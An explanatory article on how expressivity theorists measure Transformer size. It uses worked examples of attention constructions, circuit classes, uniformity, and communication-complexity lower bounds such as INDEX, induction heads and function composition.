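# How theorists measure the size of a Transformer: depth, width, embedding dimension, weight norms and precision

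## What do theorists count when they measure a Transformer?

A Transformer is the kind of neural network inside nearly all large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token by itself. Expressivity theorists study what such a network can compute when its weights, the adjustable numbers in its layers, can be chosen freely. The answer depends on the network's size, so theorists separately measure the number of layers, the length of the lists, the number of attention units, the magnitude of the weights and the number of bits used for each number.

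A network can express a solution to a task if some setting of its weights solves the task. Training adjusts the weights step by step on examples, and it may miss such a setting even when one exists. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) calls expressivity a prerequisite for trainability. If no setting of the weights solves a task, no training method will find one.

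Most results are either constructions or lower bounds. A construction exhibits weights that do the job and so shows that certain resources suffice. A lower bound shows that fewer resources cannot suffice, which is usually harder, because the proof has to dispose of every possible choice of weights and not just the ones somebody thought of. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point about the P versus NP problem in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): a proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among much else, that every neural network of feasible size fails on some hard search problem. Lower bounds for small Transformers aim much lower than that, but they too must cover all weights. (A warning for anyone who reads the literature: Strobl and colleagues use "lower bound" for what Transformers can do and "upper bound" for what they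 cannot. Here a lower bound is always a minimum on resources.)

### One input through one layer

Let N be the context length, the number of tokens in the input. Before the first layer, token i becomes a vector x(i) of D numbers, usually the sum of a vector for the token's identity and a vector for its position. D is the model width, and the vector still has D numbers after each layer.

An attention head has three weight matrices, Q, K and V. Multiplying token i's vector by Q gives the token's query q(i). Multiplying the same vector by K gives its key k(i), and multiplying it by V gives its value v(i). The query, key and value have m coordinates each, and m is the embedding dimension. The head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j by taking their inner product, which gives a score:

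s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j)

Practical Transformers also divide the score by √m, but a construction can absorb that factor into Q. The softmax function then converts the N scores for token i into N positive attention weights that sum to 1:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, N))]

The head returns the weighted average of the values:

r(i) = a(i, 1) v(1) + … + a(i, N) v(N)

This average is the only point in the layer where information passes from one token to another. A layer has H heads working side by side, each with its own matrices. A further matrix O for each head maps the m returned coordinates back to D, and the layer adds the results of all the heads to the vector that was already there:

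y(i) = x(i) + the sum over heads of O r(i)

Last comes the feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which acts on each token separately:

x′(i) = y(i) + B ReLU(A y(i) + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of rows of A is the number of hidden units, called the MLP width. The Notre Dame lecture notes *Transformers* (2024) give 4D as the usual width in applications, whereas theoretical constructions use as many or as few units as necessary. Both steps add the old vector back in, which is called the residual connection. The network repeats these steps L times, with new weights each time, and L is its depth.

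Two more resources, precision and weight norm, apply at every step. The precision p is the number of bits the network uses to store each number. The weight norm measures how large the entries of the matrices are, for instance by the largest absolute value among them. Larger entries in Q or K push the scores further apart and so concentrate the attention. Another reason theorists often limit the norm is that this controls how far the output can move when the input changes a little and rules out pathological behaviour, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains.

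The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, as do many theoretical papers. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer normalisation can change expressivity drastically, depending on how one models it. The equations also leave out future masking, which models that generate text use so that token i can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. Versions differ in how they treat ties. If the scores are 2, 2, 0 and 0, leftmost-hard attention (also called unique hard attention) gives weights 1, 0, 0, 0, and average-hard attention gives ½, ½, 0, 0. Softmax approaches average-hard attention as all the scores are multiplied by a larger and larger factor.

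### Four tokens and one head

Suppose each of four tokens holds one bit and points to a token whose bit it must copy. The tokens have addresses (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each token's vector needs six coordinates: two for its own address, one for its bit, two for the address it points to, and one left empty for the answer. The embedding dimension D is therefore 6. Let the bits be 0, 1, 1, 0, and let token 4 point to token 2.

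Q copies the pointer, K copies the address, and V copies the bit followed by a zero, so m = 2. The query of token 4 is (1, −1). Its inner products with the four addresses are 0, 2, −2 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 7.389, 0.135 and 1, which sum to 9.524. Dividing by this sum gives the attention weights 0.105, 0.776, 0.014 and 0.105. The weighted average of the bits is 0.776 + 0.014 = 0.790, and O writes that number into the empty slot.

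The slot holds t = 0.790, but the correct bit is 1, so the MLP has to round t up. Three hidden units compute ReLU(2t − ½), ReLU(2t − 3/2) and ReLU(t), and the MLP subtracts the second and third from the first, which gives 1.080 − 0.080 − 0.790 = 0.210. The residual connection adds this to the 0.790 already in the slot, giving exactly 1. The slot ends at 1 whenever t is at least ¾ and at 0 whenever t is at most ¼. For every pointer, the intended token gets weight 0.776 and the other three share 0.224, so t always falls in one of these ranges and the layer fetches the right bit on every possible input.

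Ten bits per number are enough for this: one for the sign, four before the binary point and five after it. Rounding every intermediate value to the nearest 1/32 turns the attention weights into 3/32, 25/32, 0 and 3/32, and the MLP still returns exactly 1.

| Resource | Symbol | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context length | N | 4 |
| Depth | L | 1 |
| Heads | H | 1 |
| Embedding dimension | m | 2 |
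| Model width | D | 6 |
| MLP width | | 3 |
| Precision | p | 10 bits |
| Representation size | Hmp | 20 bits |
| Largest weight | | 2 |

The representation size is the product Hmp, which is roughly the number of bits that attention can deliver to a token in one layer. The token receives H vectors of m numbers each, at p bits per number.

The example also shows that larger weights bring attention closer to hard attention. The score gap, the difference between the score of the intended token and the next highest, is 2. Multiplying Q by three raises the gap to 6 and token 2's attention weight from 0.776 to 0.995. With hard attention, that weight would be 1 and the MLP would not be needed.

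### Three things called width

The width of this layer depends on whose definition one uses, and Kolaitis and Sengupta alone use the word in three ways. The "width" of an attention sublayer is d, the number of coordinates per token, which is 6 here. The "hidden width" of a feed-forward sublayer is 3 here. The "width" of a whole Transformer is the product of heads, coordinates and precision, which is 60 if one counts the coordinates of the token's full vector and 20 if one counts only those a head returns. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses another measure, "volume", which is precision times model width. This is the number of bits available at each token in each layer, and it is also 60 here.

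Notation also varies between papers. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), a head returns a vector as long as the token's own, so m equals D. Strobl and colleagues instead use D for the number of layers. Separate names avoid most of the confusion: model width for D, MLP width for the number of hidden units, and representation size for Hmp.

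### Why N is the quantity that grows

Theorists can say little in general about a single network of fixed size whose inputs have a maximum length. Strobl and colleagues point out that with a maximum length, every set of strings is finite, and many of the classes that theorists want to distinguish become identical. The maximum input length in real systems also keeps rising. Theorists therefore let the input length N grow without limit and ask how fast the other resources must grow with it. Sanford and colleagues, for example, let m, H and L grow, but more slowly than N.

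The growth rates that matter most are constant, logarithmic and a power of N. As N grows from 4 to 1,048,576, log₂ N grows from 2 to 20 and √N grows from 2 to 1,024. The usual notation ignores constant factors. O(log N) means at most some constant times log N, Ω(log N) means at least some constant times it, and Θ(log N) means both.

The fetching layer scales well. With N tokens an address needs log₂ N coordinates of ±1. Let c be the factor by which Q multiplies the pointer. A token whose address differs from the pointer in k coordinates then scores 2ck below the intended one, and summing over all addresses gives the intended token an attention weight of

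(1 + e^(−2c))^(−log₂ N)

For N = 4 and c = 1, this is the 0.776 found above. For N = 1,048,576 and c = 1, it drops to 0.079, and the MLP can no longer recover the bit. Raising c to 3 at the same N brings it to 0.952. Leaving rounding aside, a layer for a million tokens therefore needs m = 20 instead of 2, D = 42 instead of 6, and query weights of 3 instead of 1. The same three hidden units are enough. Giving every position its own coordinate would also work but be much less efficient, because m would be 1,048,576, enough room for one token to hold the whole input.

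A network can also work on more tokens than the input contains. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate tokens one at a time and reads each one back before writing the next. Padding appends blank tokens to the input before the model processes it, which gives the layers more places to store and combine results. Theorists count the number of extra tokens as another resource, again measured against N.

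### AC0, TC0 and NC1

To describe how hard a task is, theorists often compare Transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that take N bits as input. The comparison is natural because both do many computations in parallel and have a fixed number of stages. In the three most commonly used classes of circuits, the number of gates grows at most polynomially in N. Theorists usually also require uniformity, which means that one simple procedure can produce the circuit for every N.

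AC0 allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, and a depth that stays constant as N grows. Checking that all the 0s in a string come before all the 1s is in AC0. For each pair of positions, a few gates test whether a 1 comes before a 0, and one large AND gate checks that this happens for no pair.

TC0 adds majority gates to AC0. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. One such gate can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, which AC0 circuits provably cannot do.

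NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow like log N. A standard example of a problem in NC1 is deciding whether N successive reshufflings of five objects return every object to its starting place. A circuit can combine neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about log₂ N rounds.

Everything in AC0 is in TC0, and everything in TC0 is in NC1. Most researchers believe, but have not proved, that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1. If it is, the reshuffling problem lies outside TC0. As of August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote, nobody knew whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

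### What to charge for

Papers also differ in which steps of the computation they charge for, and they mostly follow one of two conventions.

Communication-style work counts the resources used to move information between tokens and ignores the computation done within each token. Sanford and colleagues let the query, key and value maps be arbitrary functions of a token's vector, rather than the matrices in the equations above. These functions can differ from position to position, so the model needs no separate position vectors. It also needs no MLP between layers, because the next layer's maps can do any processing. This leaves N, L, H, m and p to count. In the fetching example, the three hidden units and the size of the weights would not be counted.

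Circuit-style work counts the operations inside each layer as well as the layers themselves. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the typical argument: take a Transformer with a constant number of layers L, build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, and wire these circuits together. Because L is constant, the combined circuit also has constant depth. Leftmost-hard attention only has to pick out one token, so AND, OR and NOT gates are enough and the Transformer stays within AC0. Softmax and average-hard attention have to average up to N numbers, which takes majority gates when each number has O(log N) bits, so the Transformer is in TC0.

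The convention affects how strong a result is. A lower bound that allows unlimited per-token computation is strong because it holds however wide the MLPs are. A construction under the same convention is weaker evidence, because it shows that the attention layers can bring the right information together, but the function that a token then applies to that information might need an enormous MLP. The circuit results can rule out tasks that the communication argument can't, but only for Transformers whose every step a small circuit can compute.

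## Which constructions are so expensive that they prove nothing?

Two early theorems established that Transformers can in principle compute almost anything. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved that they can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, as long as the inputs come from a bounded range. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Both theorems let some resource grow without limit, and older kinds of network can do the same things under that condition, so neither theorem is a reason to prefer a Transformer.

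### Universal approximation and Turing completeness

Yun and colleagues use two heads, an embedding dimension of 1 and an MLP width of 4 for every context length and accuracy, so only the depth grows. They divide the range of each input coordinate into steps of size δ, which leaves finitely many distinct inputs. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies the entire input, and further layers replace that number with the desired output.

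With two tokens of one coordinate each and δ = ¼, the possible entries are 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. If a is the smaller entry and b the larger, one attention layer adds 4(b − a) to a, which makes it the larger of the two. A later layer adds four times the new gap to b, giving b + 12(b − a). The six possible pairs give six different values (3.25, 6.5, 9.75, 3.5, 6.75 and 3.75), so this one number determines both original entries.

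The number of layers grows like N(1/δ)^(DN), where D is the number of coordinates per token. For N = 8 tokens of one coordinate each and δ = 1/10, that is 800 million layers, ignoring constant factors. Yun and colleagues point out that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because an arbitrary continuous function can take an unrelated value in every small cell of the input space, and the network has to store all these values. By their count, an ordinary residual network that reads the whole input as one long vector needs the same order of parameters. The Transformer needs fewer, by a factor of N!, only for functions where reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way.

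They also note that any other component that identifies the whole input in this way could replace attention in the proof. Universal approximation is much older than the Transformer. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) recounts proofs for networks with a single hidden layer and for convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs.

The Turing machine simulation has one layer that reads the input and three that generate output, and its model width is 43 for a machine with 10 states and 3 symbols. The network writes one vector for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol it is reading, so longer computations require more output. To produce the next vector, the first output layer applies the machine's transition rule. The second uses attention to add up all the moves so far and find which cell of the tape the machine has reached. The third uses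 attention to find the machine's last visit to that cell and copy the symbol it wrote there.

None of these sizes depends on the input. Only the number of vectors written, a form of chain of thought, and the precision of the numbers that represent positions grow. In *Attention is Turing Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) stress that Transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position vectors, so adding positions only enlarges the alphabet. Without position information, the output of their Transformer depends only on the proportions of the symbols. It cannot distinguish ab from aabb, so it cannot decide whether the number of a's is even.

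Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time, are Turing complete if precision is unlimited. In 2019, Pérez and colleagues proved the same for the Neural GPU, an architecture based on convolutions.

### The whole input in one vector

Suppose the embedding dimension is N, the number of input tokens. Let the value vector of token j hold that token's content in coordinate j and zeros everywhere else. If every query is zero, all scores are equal and the head averages the value vectors. With four tokens holding the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, the average is (0, ¼, ¼, 0), and multiplying by 4 recovers the input. Every token now has a complete copy of the input, and an unrestricted MLP can compute any function of it, so one layer with one head is enough for any task.

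Sanford and colleagues wrote in 2024 that an embedding dimension at least as large as the input length N "trivializes" the architecture and removes any advantage of depth. This limits one of their own theorems, which converts a protocol for many small machines exchanging messages into a Transformer. If each machine can store N^δ numbers, the Transformer's embedding dimension is about N^(4δ) log N. This exceeds N once δ reaches ¼, which makes the theorem trivial.

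*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same thing happens when a single head has at least as many coordinates as the whole input. The head memorises the sequence, and the feed-forward network does all the approximating.

A limit on m alone would not exclude the construction, because N heads with m = 1, each attending to a different position, collect the same information. The limit has to apply to the number of heads and the embedding dimension together.

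### The whole input in one number

Even a head with m = 1 can gather the whole input if its numbers have enough bits. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) gives a construction in which the token at position i has the value 2^(i−1) if its bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One head then averages all the values.

If N = 8 and the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, then the ones are at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. The values add up to 1 + 4 + 8 + 64 = 77, and the head returns 77/8 = 9.625. Multiplying by 8 gives 77 again, which is 01001101 in binary, the input in reverse order.

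The average can be as large as 255/8, or 11111.111 in binary, so it takes eight bits, with five before the binary point and three after it. With only one bit after the point, the head would have to round to the nearest half. The sums 75, 76 and 77 would then all give 9.5, so the MLP would receive the same value for three different inputs. In general this method needs N bits of precision, so the representation size Hmp is at least N, as it was for the long vector.

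Packing also allows computation. Siegelmann and Sontag use it to simulate a Turing machine with a recurrent network that has a fixed number of neurons. They write a string of bits as a base-4 fraction x, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0, so that 100110 becomes 0.311331. The first digit is 3 exactly when x is at least ¾, and 1 exactly when x is below ½. A single unit that computes 4x − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1 therefore outputs the first bit. Equally simple operations add and remove bits, so this one number serves as unlimited memory.

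Limiting the precision of the initial token vectors is not enough to prevent packing. In another construction from Merrill and colleagues, the token at position i has the value 1/pᵢ if its bit is 1, where pᵢ is the i-th prime number. Each of these fractions takes only O(log N) bits to write down. For the same eight-bit input, however, the sum is

1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/17 = 1073/1190

and 1190 is divisible by 2, 5, 7 and 17, the primes for positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. The denominator therefore records the entire input. If the numbers may be arbitrary fractions, a one-layer Transformer with average-hard attention can recognise every set of binary strings whatsoever.

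The same paper shows how much the number format matters. If every denominator must be a power of two, as in ordinary computer arithmetic, a sum of N numbers of O(log N) bits each still has only O(log N) bits, so no token can hold the whole input. The Transformers that could recognise every language can then recognise only those in TC0. The precision limit therefore has to apply at every step of the computation.

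### A hidden unit for every possible input

The constructions above leave the last step to an unrestricted MLP. If the MLP has to compute an arbitrary function of N bits, it can do so with one hidden unit for each possible input. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 that unit is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅ − x₆ + x₇ − x₈ − 3)

The unit returns 1 on exactly this input. Any other input changes at least one bit, which lowers the sum inside the unit by at least 1, so it returns 0. The output layer adds up the units for the inputs whose answer is "yes". The MLP is now a lookup table with one unit per input, which means 256 units for 8 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

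Limiting MLP width excludes this table only if depth is also limited. The network of Yun and colleagues has only four hidden units per layer and stores its table of outputs across an exponential number of layers.

Lookup tables are not always too large, however. A table for c bits has 2^c entries, so if a token holds only 3 log₂ N bits, the table has N³ entries, which is polynomial in N. Merrill and colleagues use this to replace every MLP in a Transformer with a small circuit. If the token holds √N bits, the table has 2^√N entries, which is 2^1024 for N = 1,048,576. A construction can hide a table this large if its stated size leaves out the MLPs.

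### A separate network for every length

The remaining degenerate construction is tiny by every measure discussed so far. It takes strings written with a single symbol (1, 11, 111 and so on) and accepts the string of length N if the N-th machine in a numbered list of all Turing machines eventually halts. No algorithm can decide this for every N, because it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved undecidable.

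Yet for each N there is a Transformer that gives the right answer. Only one string has length N, so the network can ignore its input and return a constant, using a single bias set to 0 or 1. Depth, number of heads, embedding dimension, MLP width and precision can all be 1. But nobody can work out which constant to use for every N. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, describe the corresponding families of circuits as having infinite description length, which makes them physically unrealisable.

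Uniformity, the requirement that one simple procedure produce the network for every N, excludes such families. No such procedure can exist in the halting example, because running it and reading off the bias would reveal whether the N-th machine halts.

The procedure has to be simple because it could otherwise take an enormous amount of time to answer a hard but decidable question about N and then write the answer into the bias. Usually it must be a Turing machine with only O(log N) working memory, a condition known as L-uniformity. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* also requires a second machine with the same memory limit to compute the vector for each position, so that answers cannot be hidden there either. Pérez and colleagues likewise limit the time for computing token embeddings and checking the stopping condition, to prevent "cheating".

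Full uniformity is stricter still and requires one fixed set of weights to work for every length. Real language models use the same weights for all inputs up to their maximum length, but many theoretical constructions have a width or weights that depend on N.

Uniformity also affects what one can conclude from a limit on Transformers. In 2021, Merrill and colleagues placed Transformers with average-hard attention in non-uniform TC0, a class that contains some undecidable problems and so is not contained in P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal placed Transformers with O(log N) bits of precision in uniform TC0, which is contained in P.

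### Where to draw the line

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, compare what Transformers of total size N^o(1) and N^Ω(1) can do. A quantity is N^o(1) if it eventually falls below every fixed positive power of N, as constants and powers of log N do. It is N^Ω(1) if it eventually stays above some fixed positive power of N, such as N^0.1.

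They chose the communication-style convention and left the MLPs out of their measure of size because context lengths had outgrown head dimensions, while the MLPs were much larger than the heads. The largest GPT-3 model had a context length of 2,048 and an embedding dimension of 128 per head, and GPT-4's context length reached 32,000. GPT-3's MLPs had 12,288 dimensions.

The trend as context length grows supports this line better than GPT-3's figures, which would not justify it alone. GPT-3's head dimension of 128 is about 2,048^0.64, well above the square root of its context length, N. But if the head dimension stays at 128, the exponent falls to 0.47 at 32,000 tokens and to 0.35 at 1,048,576. It keeps falling towards zero as N grows, which is what N^o(1) means.

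Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a token needs about log₂ N bits to name one of N positions, as does *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. Requiring every resource to stay constant as N grows would therefore exclude even a pointer to another token. Logarithmic precision allows such pointers but does not let one number store a long input.

Not everyone uses the same limit. In 2024, Sanford and colleagues required only that m grow more slowly than N. Their construction for finding the connected parts of a graph, which has m = O(N^ε) for a small fixed ε, meets this limit but is inefficient by their 2023 standard.

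### Does the line mean anything at a fixed length?

One can object that all of this is convention, and that growth rates reveal nothing about a network with a given context length. The numbers give the objection some force:

| Growth rate | N = 2,048 | N = 32,000 | N = 1,048,576 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N^0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4 |
| log₂ N | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| (log₂ N)² | 121 | 224 | 400 |
| √N | 45 | 179 | 1,024 |
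| N | 2,048 | 32,000 | 1,048,576 |

At every length in the table, the "inefficient" N^0.1 is smaller than the "efficient" log₂ N, and it does not overtake log₂ N until N is about 5 × 10¹⁷. The degenerate constructions are not obviously out of reach either. A head with 128 coordinates of 16 bits each returns 2,048 bits, one for every token in GPT-3's context. One head would therefore have room for the whole input if each token were a single bit, though tokens of text carry more. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that the limits they prove hold for sufficiently large N, and that a Transformer might solve the same problems easily when N is small.

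A growth rate describes how the required head dimension m increases with the context length N. Doubling the context from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens adds 2,048 coordinates to the head if a construction needs m = N, but only one if it needs m = log₂ N. This difference matters for models whose context lengths have grown much faster than their head dimensions.

In many cases the exact position of the line also makes no difference. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) study a task in which each token lists q positions and must return the average of the vectors stored there. An attention head can do this with a size that grows like a power of q and log N. A recurrent network needs a memory of order N bits, and a fully connected network needs a first hidden layer whose width is at least proportional to N. For small q, any line between a power of log N and N therefore separates attention from the other two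 architectures, a difference that universality theorems cannot show. The line's position does matter for results in between, such as the N^ε construction for graphs, where stating the growth rate is more informative than calling the network efficient or inefficient.

Some lower bounds also apply at a fixed context length. Yu and colleagues study one-layer Transformers with bounded weights on tasks that combine several features of the input, such as adding a sequence's largest entry to its smallest. Suppose there are two features, one head of dimension m, and a sequence of length N = 2,048. To bring the error below ε, the network needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^k parameters as ε shrinks, where k is 126.5 for m = 2 and 2.9 for m = 128. At m = 2,048, their formula makes k negative and the bound disappears, because the head can now hold the whole input.

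## How much information can one attention layer gather?

One attention layer can deliver roughly Hmp bits to a token, but many tasks seem to need far less. To copy one bit from the context, a head needs to deliver only that bit, provided it attends to the right token. If the receiving token's vector doesn't determine which token to attend to, the layer has to deliver enough information to answer every question that might come up. Theorists measure this amount with communication complexity, the study of how many bits people who hold different parts of an input must exchange to compute something together.

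### Alice, Bob and INDEX

In the INDEX problem, Alice holds a string of n bits, f₁ to fₙ, and Bob holds a position i between 1 and n. Alice sends Bob one message, Bob sends nothing back, and Bob must then name the bit fᵢ. Both can compute as much as they like, and only the length of the message counts.

Alice cannot send fewer bits than the whole string contains. Suppose n = 3 and her message has two bits. There are eight strings but only four messages, so at least two strings share a message. Suppose these are 101 and 100, which differ in the third position. When Bob's position is 3, he gives the same answer for both strings, so he is wrong for one of them. The same argument rules out every message shorter than n bits, for any n.

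Without the one-way rule, Bob could first send his position, using about log₂ n bits, and Alice could reply with one bit. For n = 1,048,576, they would need 21 bits instead of more than a million.

To apply INDEX to a Transformer, theorists divide the input tokens between Alice and Bob, who compute the layer's output together. If the layer solves a task that contains INDEX, Alice and Bob can solve INDEX too, and a small layer would let them do so with a shorter message than INDEX requires.

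### The induction heads task

An induction head is an attention head, common in trained language models, that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the sequence A C B A, the output at the last A is C. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer Transformer needs Hmp = Ω(N) to solve this task for N tokens, even with an alphabet of only three symbols.

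Let the symbols be 0, 1 and ?. Alice and Bob together build the sequence

e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … eₙ fₙ ?

in which the f's are Alice's bits. Bob writes ? for the e at his position i and 0 for all the others. The length is N = 2n + 1. If Alice's string is 101 and Bob's position is 3, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?. The last token is ?, the most recent earlier ? is the fifth token, and the token after it is 1, which is f₃. The correct output at the last token is always the bit that Bob needs.

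Now take one head. The last token is ? whatever Alice and Bob hold, so both of them know its query q. In the first layer, the key and value of a token depend only on that token and its position, so Alice can compute them for her tokens and Bob for his. Write w(j) for exp(q · k(j)). The head returns

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

Here A is the sum of w(j) v(j) over Alice's tokens, and Z_A is the sum of w(j) over the same tokens. B and Z_B are the corresponding sums over Bob's tokens and the final ?. Alice sends Bob A, which has m coordinates, and Z_A, which is one number. Bob then computes (A + B)/(Z_A + Z_B). They do this for every head, which gives Bob the full attention output at the last token. He applies the rest of the layer himself and reads off fᵢ.

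A and Z_A are sums of exponentials and can be very large, so Alice sends the ratio A/Z_A and the logarithm of Z_A instead. The ratio is a weighted average of her value vectors, so its coordinates are no larger than theirs and take O(p) bits each. The logarithm adds one number per head, which does not change the order of the total number of bits. If Alice rounds these to within 2^(−3p), Bob recovers each coordinate of the head's output to within 2^(−p). By the definition of p-bit precision, an error that small does not affect the answer.

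The whole message therefore has at most C · Hmp bits for some constant C. INDEX requires n = (N − 1)/2 bits, so

Hmp ≥ (N − 1) / (2C)

and the proof is complete.

A layer that is too small can fail to distinguish different strings. Suppose a head gives all tokens the same score, and the value of each of Alice's tokens is its bit. Alice then sends A = 2 and Z_A = 3 for 101, 110 and 011, so Bob cannot tell these strings apart. Packing her bits into one number would separate all eight three-bit strings, but that number takes as many bits as the string itself.

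The bound does not depend on the size of the MLP, because Bob runs the MLP on his own and only messages count. Sanford and colleagues allow an arbitrary function in place of the MLP, so the bound covers even a lookup table. Large weights affect the bound only through the precision they require.

Two layers are enough, with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and O(log N) bits of precision. The first layer copies into each token the symbol before it, and the last token can then search for a token whose predecessor was ?. The proof for one layer doesn't extend to two, because after the first layer Alice's tokens have attended to Bob's, so she can't compute their second-layer keys and values alone. She and Bob would have to reconstruct the first layer's output at all N tokens, which takes about N · Hmp bits, more than sending the whole input. Lower bounds for several layers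 need a more elaborate game, such as the one by Chen, Peng and Wu that *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) summarises.

### Composing two functions

A question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" combines two functions, one from people to their mothers and another from people to their professions. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts that list all n entries of a function g, then all n entries of a function f, and end with a query x. The correct answer is f(g(x)). They proved that one layer cannot answer every such query if

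H(m + 1)p < n log₂ n

The 1 in m + 1 accounts for the denominator of the softmax. When the functions are random, the layer answers incorrectly with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the difference between the two sides.

The proof imagines three people. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier knows x and must compute f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other, and only Faye's bits count. Grace can therefore send as much as she likes, so we can assume Xavier learns g(x). He still needs the value of f at that entry, but Faye does not know which entry it is. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so with fewer than n log₂ n bits Faye must send the same message for two different functions. Xavier cannot be right for both when he needs an entry where they differ.

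A layer of realistic size, with 96 heads of 128 coordinates at 16 bits, has H(m + 1)p = 198,144, so the theorem applies only when each function has more than about 14,300 entries. With twice that many entries, the layer must be wrong at least 18% of the time, and this minimum error rate approaches one third as n grows. Peng and colleagues point out that the communication argument cannot give a much higher minimum, because Faye could send as many entries of f as fit, and Xavier would then fail at most about three times as often as the bound requires. A real layer probably does much worse than Faye, because she can use any code, while attention sends only weighted sums.

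Peng and colleagues offer the theorem as part of an explanation of why language models hallucinate. That goes well beyond what a result about one layer can support. Language models have many layers, and Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) note in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* that two are enough to compose functions. Peng and colleagues also say that the communication argument breaks down for multiple layers.

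Grace simply reveals g(x), so the proof concerns looking up a single entry of f, and the composition is not really the hard part. As Peng and colleagues remark, the proof also works for a prompt that lists many famous people's birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. The last token's query cannot depend on the name, because the name is in an earlier token.

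When the last token does contain the address, one layer is enough. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, give a construction for an input of bits followed by a token that holds a number k, where the task is to return the k-th bit. The score for position j is

4γkj − 2γj² = 2γk² − 2γ(j − k)²

which is highest at j = k, and a large γ concentrates the attention there. This doesn't contradict the lower bound. Alice cannot compute her sums here without knowing the query, which depends on k. Bob would have to send it to her first, and INDEX is cheap when Bob speaks first.

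### Pairs and triples

In 2023, Sanford and colleagues compared two tasks in which each token i holds a number xᵢ between 1 and M. In Match2, the output at token i is 1 if xᵢ + xⱼ is divisible by M for some j. In Match3, it is 1 if xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ is divisible by M for some j and k.

One head with m = 3 solves Match2 for every N, with O(log M) bits of precision, as long as M grows no faster than a power of N. The construction places each number xᵢ on a circle at the angle θᵢ = 2πxᵢ/M. The query of token i is c(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1) and the key of token j is (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0), so the score is c · cos(θᵢ + θⱼ). This score reaches its maximum, c, exactly when xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M. An extra blank token has the key (0, 0, 1), so its score is always c. Its value is 0, and every other token has value 1.

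Let M = 10 and c = 20, and let the tokens be 3, 7 and 4. Token 3 has a score of 20 with both token 7 and the blank, and its other scores are negative. It therefore divides its attention equally between these two, and the head returns 0.5. Token 4 has no partner, and its best score is 16.2, with token 7, against 20 for the blank, so the head returns 0.02. An MLP with two hidden units can turn these values into 1 and 0. With more tokens or a larger M, c has to grow to keep the total attention on near misses small.

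Match3 is much harder for one layer. For some constant a > 0, all sufficiently large N and all M ≥ N + 1, no one-layer Transformer with

Hmp ≤ aN / log log N

can solve it. The proof uses another communication problem, set disjointness, in which Alice and Bob each hold n bits and must decide whether both have a 1 in the same position. This takes at least n bits of communication even if they take turns speaking.

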